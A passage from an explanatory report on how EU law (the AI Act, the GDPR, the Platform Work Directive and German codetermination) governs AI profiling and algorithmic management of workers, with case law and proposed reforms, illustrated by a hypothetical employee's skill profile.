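- give employers instructions that state its accuracy and known limitations
- design it so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it
- assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents

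The duty to state a system's accuracy could be valuable, because vendors of skill profilers currently publish very little about it. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum. A provider might also choose a measure that makes its system look good, such as how often employees confirm its suggestions.

### What employers must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The table shows what they might mean if Joan's employer used a high-risk profiler.

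| Duty | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | The company doesn't use a tool sold for planning courses to decide who loses their job |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Joan's manager has time to ask about her phone calls and the power to change her level |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, where the employer controls it | The company adds a record of help given by phone |
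| Monitor the system, and report serious risks and suspend its use | The company stops using the profiler after finding that it consistently underrates part-timers |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | The company can check when Joan's level changed |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Joan and her union hear about the profiler before it reads any tickets |
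| Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them | Joan learns that the company used her profile to draw up the shortlist |

Some of these duties are weaker than they look. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than an annual appraisal cycle, so an employer could delete a log from March before Joan disputes her rating in December. Human oversight also won't correct Joan's level if her manager doesn't know about the phone calls.

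Article 86 gives workers a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the worker must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Dismissal would normally qualify, but being assigned dull tickets might not. The employer has to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Joan could learn that her database level put her on the shortlist, which would give her something to challenge. But the employer wouldn't have to trace how the language model arrived at 2.0, and may not be able to.

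Public bodies and private companies that provide public services, such as running a public hospital, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Banks and insurers must do one when they use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Joan's employer, a private software company, would not need one for its profiler.

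Most of these rules carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break them, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million would therefore pay no more than €600,000. Workers can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

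### The ban on inferring emotions

The Act already bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's guidance limits this ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or the way they move, speak or type. This includes facial expressions and typing rhythm, but not the content of typed text. A call centre in the EU therefore can't use software that detects anger in a worker's voice. The ban doesn't apply to the British call centres in Pannini and Benassi's study, because the UK is outside the EU.

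This leaves out the method an AI agent is most likely to use. An agent that reads Joan's messages and reports that she seems unhappy is using text, so on the Commission's reading it would be legal under this rule. It could still be high-risk if the employer used it to monitor her behaviour. Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could interpret it more broadly than the Commission does.

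The ban's exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, an employer can't justify tracking its staff's general stress levels as a safety measure. Systems that qualify for an exception still count as high-risk. Fatigue and pain are not emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't stop a haulage company from using a camera that warns a sleepy driver.

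### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council moved the main date for employers by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | Provider and employer duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
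| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amending law also weakened the AI literacy duty. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The transparency rules were not delayed, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. They could already apply to an AI clone of a manager. If the clone answers Joan's questions, its provider must make sure she knows she isn't talking to the manager, unless this is obvious.

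The amending law didn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. However, the article only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that the right has no practical effect until then.

Many systems already in use may never have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. These will apply to a system launched before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council apply this exemption to whole product lines, so a vendor that sells one copy of a profiler in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. The ban on inferring emotions still applies to older systems.

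AI agents may lose this protection sooner than other software because vendors often replace the language models they run on. A new model could change how the software rates everyone, which would seem to be a significant change, but the amending law doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as one.

### Does the Act go far enough?

Providers of worker-assessment systems check their own compliance. Among the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. A vendor that wants to launch a product has a reason to assess it leniently. Authorities can reopen the assessment and fine the vendor for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice the problem.

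Regulators are most likely to miss systems that providers say have no purpose on the Act's list. For example, a provider that decides its colleague directory isn't on the list doesn't have to register anything. Providers that use the exemption for listed systems still have to document their reasons and register the system, although the amending law removed the summary of those reasons from the register. Checking every scheduling and profiling tool independently would be slow and expensive, and might put small vendors out of business, but regulators could get much of the benefit by inspecting a random sample of products, including some that providers consider outside the list.

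The Act also gives workers a right to information but no right to bargain. Joan's employer must tell her union about the profiler but doesn't have to change anything in response, so the notice will be most useful where workers already have the power to act on it. The Act allows countries to pass laws that protect workers better and unions to negotiate stronger agreements.

A third weakness is that the Act covers only AI. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows rules written by people, such as a help-desk tool that flags anyone who closes too few tickets. Yet most of the evidence of harm to workers comes from simple tools like scanners, timers and quotas. An employer could avoid the Act's duties by replacing an AI profiler with a crude ticket count.

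The best argument for the Act is that it sets requirements before harm occurs. Without it, Joan might have to lose her job before anyone examined the profiler. The Act requires the provider to check the system for bias and state its accuracy before selling it. Under the draft guidelines, a system can't escape the requirements just because a manager makes the final decision. These are improvements, although nobody can yet know how well they will work.

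The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by pointing out that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that enforce the Act. Companies would have had to guess what the rules required, and different countries might have applied them differently. The Commission added to this uncertainty by missing its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the missed deadline played a key role in speeding up the amending law. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

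It makes sense to postpone duties that companies can't yet understand, but the delay also gives vendors 16 more months to launch systems that may never have to comply. Lawmakers could have avoided this by postponing the duties to December 2027 while keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. Vendors would have had the same extra time to prepare, and systems launched between those dates would eventually have had to comply.

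## What do European data protection, platform work and codetermination laws add?

Most of the AI Act's duties for employers start only in December 2027, and the Act doesn't cover simple tools such as one that counts tickets. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers any software that processes data about an identifiable worker, with or without AI. Platform workers are gaining rights under a separate directive, and in some countries elected employee representatives can block a monitoring system.

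### Why consent is a weak basis

An employer needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Consent is one, but it counts only if the person gives it freely. If Joan's manager asks her to let an AI agent read her tickets, she may worry about what happens if she refuses. Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work* quotes official guidelines under which employees are "almost never" able to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely.

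Employers therefore tend to use other grounds. One covers data they need to carry out the employment contract, such as the bank details they use to pay Joan. Profiling more often relies on "legitimate interests". The employer must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the workers' interests don't outweigh its own. If Joan objects, the employer has to show compelling reasons to continue.

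Employers need a further justification to process sensitive data, including data on health and union membership. If Joan mentions her migraines in the team chat, an agent that reads the chat is probably processing health data, even if her employer only wanted to know about her database skills.

The GDPR also limits the reuse of data. An employer that stores email to catch phishing can't simply use the archive for appraisals. It must either show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or find another legal justification.

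The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, also protects private messages. Adams-Prassl cites *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), in which a company read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't checked whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

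### Amazon's French warehouses

The best-known workplace case under these rules began with complaints from Amazon's warehouse staff in France. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, inspected two warehouses and the offices of Amazon France Logistique in November 2019, and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. The CNIL called the company's staff surveillance system "excessively intrusive", according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024).

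The CNIL objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from workers' handheld scanners. It thought such precise timing could force workers to justify every short pause. Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which accepted all three indicators on 23 December 2025. The trade news site PPC Land gives the court's reasons.

| Indicator | What it recorded | Why the court accepted it |
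|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while a worker stores goods | It helped find handling errors and didn't set a working speed |
| "Idle time" | More than ten minutes in a row without a scan | It ignored shorter pauses and didn't control legal breaks |
| "Latency time" | Scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks | It covered only a limited part of the day |

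The court ruled against Amazon on how long it kept the data. Amazon stored every quality and productivity indicator for 31 days and argued that it needed them to advise, reassign and evaluate staff. The court held that Amazon hadn't shown why it needed each indicator for that long, and so had breached the principle of data minimisation, which allows an organisation to process only the data it needs for its purpose. Amazon didn't contest findings that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policy, had given too little information about video surveillance, and had secured the camera software poorly. The court cut the fine to €15 million.

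The judgment is a partial victory for Amazon, and it makes the GDPR look less strict on monitoring than the original fine suggested. But much depended on the details of the monitoring. It would be harder to use the same reasoning to defend a timer that logged every two-minute pause, or an indicator that managers used to make people scan faster.

The part on storage could matter more for skill profiles. Microsoft's People Skills uses up to 90 days of activity, nearly three times as long as Amazon kept its indicators. The longer period may still be lawful, because judging someone's skill may take more data than checking whether they stored a parcel correctly. But an employer would have to explain why it needs 90 days of messages as well as 90 days of tickets.

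### Seeing the profile and assessing the risks

Joan can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including her profile, and the employer normally has a month to answer. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should apply to an agent's written comments on Joan's work.

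Joan can also ask her employer to correct inaccurate data, which works best for facts. A record that Tom repaired three databases alone is wrong, and she can ask for a correction as far as it concerns her. It's harder to prove that "struggles with database faults" is inaccurate, because the employer can call it an opinion. Tom's own privacy rights also limit how much of his record she can see.

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using a system that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the employer will reduce them. The warning signs in EU regulators' guidelines include scoring people, monitoring them systematically and processing data about vulnerable people, such as employees. Two of these signs are usually enough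 to require an assessment, so a continuous skill profiler would almost always need one.

A good assessment could find the problem with Joan's phone calls before it harms her. But the employer writes the assessment itself, doesn't have to publish it, and must ask workers for their views only "where appropriate". It has to consult the regulator only if it can't reduce a high risk.

### When software decides alone

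Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissing a worker would have such an effect, while assigning them a dull task probably wouldn't. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the worker can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

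Much of the argument is about whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. The district court largely accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers on 4 April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

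In two related judgments on data requests, issued the same day, the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate trips and set fares. It also ordered Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to explain the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. Both companies cited trade secrets, but the court didn't accept this as a reason to withhold the basic explanation.

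On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 and telling them too little about it. The investigation began with a complaint from more than 170 drivers in France. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

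Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people lost income in total. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has since stopped the practices.

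In these cases, older software shut people out of work. An AI agent that locked an employee's account by itself would raise the same question, but a profile that a manager reads before deciding is harder to classify.

### When a person follows the score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed the applicant the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR.

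Suppose a software vendor scores everyone in Joan's department and her manager dismisses the five people with the lowest scores. The scoring could count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA reasoning, even though the manager signs the dismissal letters. This is an inference, because the case involved a credit agency and a bank, and the Court didn't define how strongly a decision must draw on a score. A manager who talks to everyone and regularly departs from the scores would have a good argument that Article 22 doesn't apply.

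If it does apply, Joan can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

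For Joan, such an explanation could simply be that her level would have been 2.7 instead of 2.0 with credit for the three repairs. Her employer could work this out by rerunning the software with the corrected record.

However, the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions under Article 22. If a manager gives the profile some weight, but not too much, the decision may fall outside that article. Joan could still get a copy of her data, but she might have to work out for herself how it counted against her.

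### Has the EU's data reform changed Article 22?

The Article 22 reform was still a proposal in late October 2026. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the bill would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

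Member states' governments resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to have been dropped from the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the two could negotiate a final law.

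The bill could also affect requests for data. The GDPR already lets companies refuse unfounded or excessive requests or charge a fee for them. According to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wants to extend this to people who use their access rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber argued in Amsterdam that drivers were abusing their rights by seeking data to help them bargain collectively, but the district court rejected the argument. A broad version of the new rule could make that argument more likely to succeed for employers.

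### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive sets much more specific rules for companies that organise work through an app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work this way. The directive presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

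Some data is off limits, even if the worker agrees to its use. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, including those with union representatives. It may not collect data while the worker isn't working or offering to work, predict whether they will exercise fundamental rights such as joining a union, or infer traits such as their health, religion or migration status.

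Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or help make decisions about them. They must also explain the data and main criteria the systems use, their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account. These duties cover systems that only support a human decision, so a platform can't avoid them by having someone approve the result. Workers can also take their ratings and reviews to another platform, which could keep a courier with years of good reviews from having to start from nothing.

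Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. A European courier in the position of Sandra C., the Shipt worker in Texas, would have a named contact and a fixed deadline.

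The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to overrule them, and the directive protects these overseers from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must also assess risks to their employees, such as accidents and stress, and may not use a system that puts undue pressure on employees or endangers their health.

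These rules respond to problems that courts have already seen. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling in Bologna that Deliveroo's software unlawfully penalised riders. The software reduced riders' access to shifts when they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch had counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists those three and Lithuania.

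About half of the countries that were late on 1 December were debating a bill. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published one. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called for a bill before the deadline. It also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support this idea in *Employees without Employers* because platforms in Germany use subcontractors.

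The delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. A courier in Berlin can still use the GDPR against a platform, but can't sue it for breaking the directive's ban on processing private conversations. The EU Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late in adopting a directive on whistleblowers, but the money went to the EU, not to the whistleblowers who had gone without protection.

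### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of codetermination over certain decisions, including the introduction of technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way.

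Before Joan's company can use its profiler in its Munich office, it needs an agreement with the works council. The council might accept a colleague directory but insist that managers can't see skill levels, that the software doesn't read chats, and that the company won't use profiles in dismissals. Since 2021 it has also been easier for works councils to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

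If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision binds both. This gives the works council much more influence than a right to be informed would, but not an absolute veto, because the board can approve a system the council opposes.

The conciliation board must also respect workers' privacy. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a board's approval of software that would continuously measure the work of claims handlers at an insurance company. The court found that such constant measurement was a serious intrusion and that the company's interest in efficiency didn't justify it. The software only counted work, but the court's reasoning is at least as relevant to an AI agent that also reads it.

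In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled for the employer in an early dispute over generative AI. The company had published rules that let staff use ChatGPT for work through their own accounts, and the works council had asked the court to stop this. The court reasoned that the employer couldn't see when employees used ChatGPT or what they typed, so it couldn't use the tool to monitor them. That reasoning suggests the council would have won if the tool had given managers information about employees, as a skill profiler does.

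In France, by contrast, the employer must consult its works council but doesn't need its agreement. Courts can still enforce the duty to consult. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because the company had started using them, in what it called a pilot phase, before the consultation was over.

Codetermination rights protect workers only if a works council uses them. Most small German workplaces have no council, because the law leaves it to employees to set one up. A council also needs enough time and knowledge to notice when an update to familiar office software adds a profiling function.

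### What an office employee still lacks

Joan would have clearer rights as a platform worker than she has as an office employee. The table compares EU law for the two, assuming the platform worker's country has adopted the directive.

| Issue | Platform worker | Office employee |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reading of private conversations | Banned | Allowed if the employer can justify it under the GDPR |
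| Inferring mood from written messages | Banned | No specific ban, on the Commission's reading of the AI Act |
| Predicting union activity | Banned | No specific ban, but data on union membership has extra protection |
| Explanation when software supports a human decision | Required | Certain only for high-risk AI, from December 2027 |
| Human decision on losing the job | Always required | Required unless an exception to Article 22 applies |
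| Taking ratings elsewhere | Covers ratings and reviews | Portability excludes scores that the employer has inferred |
| Safety check on the software | Explicit duty towards employees | Part of the general duty to assess risks at work |

National law can fill some of these gaps, as German codetermination does, but others are harder to fill with data protection law. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. An employer could collect very little data about Joan, delete it every week and still demand twice as many tickets as anyone can close properly.

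Adams-Prassl adds that the GDPR deals poorly with harm to groups and with anonymous data. Whole Foods, for example, scored entire stores for union risk. If no individual is identifiable in such data, the GDPR doesn't apply, even though the scores could still harm the workers.

Employers can reply that the existing laws are enough. A German company that wants to profile its staff must find a legal basis, assess the risks, answer workers' requests for their data, keep people involved in major decisions and reach an agreement with its works council. From December 2027 it will also have to follow the AI Act. Another law could repeat these duties in slightly different words, which would add legal work without protecting anyone better. Small firms would find this hardest and might give up software that schedules shifts more fairly than a manager.

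Business groups consider the present rules too heavy. In a *Joint Business Statement* (2026), employers' federations from several countries, including Norway and Belgium, called the Council's June draft of the data reform "unacceptable" because it kept too little of the promised simplification. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv likewise complains that the reform has taken a step in the wrong direction. Both documents are about data rules in general, so they don't show that employers find the protection of workers adequate.

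The employers' argument is strongest in a large German company with an active works council. It is much weaker for someone like Joan, who works in a small firm without one, because she would have to enforce most of these rights herself against her own employer. Regulators can enforce them for her, but slowly. Amazon's case took six years from the first inspection to the final judgment, and the Uber drivers who complained in 2020 are still waiting for a ruling on the appeal.

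## What new rules is the EU considering?

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Such a law could give Joan many of the rights that platform workers are now gaining. With few exceptions only the Commission can propose EU laws, so the vote didn't change anybody's rights, but it did oblige the Commission to respond. According to Cooper's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*, the Commission has three months to answer such a request and must explain a refusal in detail.

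Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission repeated a commitment to respond with legislation but left the content open until it had consulted unions and employers. The Commission plans to include the subject in a larger package called the Quality Jobs Act, which it had not published by 5 December 2026. Parliament's resolution is therefore the most detailed official outline of what the rules might be.

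### What Parliament asked for

The resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), ends with eleven recommendations for a law that would cover every worker and employer in the EU and give agency staff the same protection as direct employees. The law would apply to automated systems that monitor workers, or that make or support decisions about them, whether or not they use AI. Joan's employer therefore couldn't avoid any of its duties by replacing an AI agent that reads the tickets with a simple ticket counter. But Parliament wants to define "worker" as EU labour law does, which would probably leave out a genuinely self-employed engineer, even if the company scored them in the same way.

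Employers would have to tell workers and their representatives in writing which systems they use or plan to use. They would also have to explain which decisions the systems affect, who oversees them, what data they collect and who receives it. New employees would get this information by their first working day, and job applicants when they apply. In a poll that Parliament cites, fewer than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation.

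Unlike the rules for platforms, the recommendation doesn't explicitly require employers to disclose how much each criterion counts. Joan could learn that the profiler reads her tickets and chats, but not that a ticket's difficulty matters far more than a colleague's thanks.

Employers would also have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating a system if the change would directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. Switching an AI agent to a new language model could count as such an update. The consultation would cover workload, health, the data collected and the measures against bias.

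Parliament would attach this duty to consult to a 2002 EU directive on informing and consulting employees. The directive requires employers to try to reach agreement on such decisions but lets them go ahead without it. It covers only companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country, so many small firms would have no duty to consult.

The resolution also calls for a ban on collecting or otherwise processing:

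- data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, their cognitive activity or their bodies (biometric data)
- private communications, including those with colleagues and workers' representatives, unless a legal duty or a threat to someone's life requires it
- data about workers while they are off duty or in private spaces
- data used to predict whether they will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union
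- sensitive data, such as health or religion, and inferences about it

Parliament's version goes well beyond the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions, which the Commission interprets as not covering written text. It would prohibit an agent from reading Joan's messages and reporting that she seems unhappy.

Some of the wording is too broad to become law unchanged. Employers need health data to pay sick leave or adapt a desk for someone with a bad back, but Parliament's exception for legal duties covers only private communications. A camera that warns a sleepy lorry driver might also count as monitoring a neurological state.

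Under the resolution, a person would always have to decide whether to hire or dismiss someone, renew their contract, change their pay or discipline them. Software could still allocate tasks and rate performance under human supervision, but workers could ask for an explanation of the result. Joan could ask why her level is 2.0 as soon as she sees it. Under current law, she would probably have to wait until the level contributed to a decision as serious as dismissal.

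If a review found that a decision had infringed a worker's rights, her employer would have to remedy the infringement, which could mean changing the software, switching it off or compensating her. Workers and their representatives could also ask for a check of the whole system if they had good reason to suspect bias or a danger to health.

Employers would have to work with workers' representatives to assess whether a system could cause accidents, stress or undue pressure. Parliament doesn't propose any limit on targets or pace, but it wants labour inspectorates to monitor these systems alongside data protection authorities. Inspectors already visit workplaces to check for other dangers, so they may be more likely to notice a punishing quota, but inspectorates would need staff who understand the software. Workers who use their rights would have protection from retaliation and access to evidence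 in court. The recommendations don't set a level for fines.

### The Quality Jobs Act

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the Quality Jobs Act in her 2025 State of the Union address. In a first consultation in December 2025 and January 2026, the Commission heard from 12 unions and 22 employers' organisations. A second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) only briefly describes the aims for algorithmic management, which are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect workers from excessive monitoring. The consultation also covered health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

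*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, points out that the AI Act places fewer duties on employers than on the companies that build the systems, and that the GDPR leaves room for argument about which kinds of monitoring are lawful. The Commission also wants to encourage the use of AI at work and may try to reduce paperwork. It will have to reconcile this with new safeguards, since assessments and written notices add paperwork.

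In late August, Angene (2026) wrote in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission had yet to settle the structure of the legislative package. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of the Act, hoped it would be adopted in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. On 3 December the Commission was still preparing to present the Act that month, according to Avanti's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* (2026).

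Negotiators will have to weigh the chapter on algorithms against other demands. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand limits on subcontracting. The building workers' federation EFBWW, which helped organise the rally, said that it and two other federations would judge the Act by whether it contains binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. If one law covers all these issues, negotiators could weaken the rules on algorithms to get agreement on the rest.

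Joan would also have to wait, because Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and countries must then write the directive into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws, which most countries missed. At that pace, a proposal made in December 2026 would give her new rights at the end of 2031.

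### What unions and employers want

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a separate directive on AI and algorithms at work. The demands outlined in its *Quality Jobs Act* (2025) would make employers disclose the logic and effects of their AI, share relevant data with workers' representatives and involve unions in decisions to deploy AI. Workers could challenge and overturn AI decisions. That right sounds stronger than Parliament's right to ask for a review, which the employer would carry out. ETUC (2026) repeated the call for binding legislation in its reply to the first consultation.

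IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, says unions are reporting automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and heavier workloads. These reports show that such things happen, but not how often. The legal argument for a new law doesn't depend on how common they are. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act and the GDPR each protect some workers from some systems, but none covers every tool in an ordinary workplace.

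Aloisi and De Stefano also want more than consultation, which gives workers little influence when it comes late. They argue for collective bargaining over a system's introduction and design. They would also require employers to suspend harmful systems and take responsibility for software they buy, so Joan's employer couldn't answer her complaint by telling her to contact the vendor.

BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, sees less need for action. According to Pape, it considers jobs in Europe generally good, and much better than in other regions, and sees the main problems as an ageing workforce and a mismatch between workers' skills and those employers need. It warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and that some measures could undermine negotiations between employers and unions. On algorithms, BusinessEurope and the German employers' association BDA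 argue that existing law is sufficient and that new duties would slow adoption.

A company that can't find a database engineer has good reason to want software that identifies current employees who could do the job, and a long approval process could delay its use.

Evidence on how much worker protection slows adoption is only indirect. In the OECD's employer survey, most firms in the four EU countries used algorithmic management, though the share was lower than in the United States. The lower share fits the employers' argument, but majority use in the EU countries shows that the technology can spread widely under stronger labour law. The EU countries also differ from the United States in many other ways, and the survey counted mostly simple software, so the figures can't be used to predict what would happen with AI agents.

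A delay can also be useful. If consultation holds up Joan's profiler for two months and someone notices the missing phone calls, her employer gets a better profiler. But the employer gains nothing from entering the same facts on three forms. Parliament partly accepts this objection, since it asked the Commission to avoid overlapping rules and to assess the effect on competitiveness and small firms before proposing anything.

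### Eight options from Oxford

In *Regulating AI at Work*, published in June 2026, the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl sets out eight options for lawmakers. Several resemble Parliament's recommendations, but some go further.

| Option | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ban monitoring in private settings, and for purposes such as predicting union activity | The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, even when its use harms a group |
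| Allow algorithmic management only if it is proportionate and necessary for the employment contract, a legal duty or someone's vital interests | Employers can rely on their own "legitimate interests", or on consent that workers can't freely refuse |
| Tell applicants and workers about each system, and repeat this at least once a year | Employers know far more than workers about the data and criteria |
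| Give representatives the same information, and let them sue or complain for a group | One worker can't see a pattern that affects many |
| Ban automated dismissal | The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions has exceptions |
| Give workers a right to an explanation, a human review and correction of wrong decisions | The AI Act gives individuals few rights, and the GDPR deals poorly with inferences |
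| Consult representatives on developing, buying and configuring a system as well as deploying it | EU consultation law doesn't mention algorithms, so employers can dispute whether it applies |
| Assess the effects on working conditions every year and publish the results | The AI Act treats software as a product and does little to follow its use in a particular workplace |

The limit on legal grounds is the most radical option. Joan's company could employ her for years without a skill profile, so it would struggle to show that profiling her is strictly necessary for her contract. The rule might prevent most of the harms by itself. But it could also rule out a directory that helps colleagues find an expert, even if everyone listed wanted to be included, because their consent wouldn't count.

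The notices could be hard to write. Adams-Prassl wants them to be concise but also to include all the inputs, the logic and the weight of each factor. For a program that only counts tickets, a notice could do this in a few lines. An agent built on a language model has billions of internal numbers, and none of them is the weight of "speed" or "difficulty". The right to correct a wrong decision may help Joan more, because she could use it without understanding the model. She would only have to show that Tom's three repairs were partly hers.

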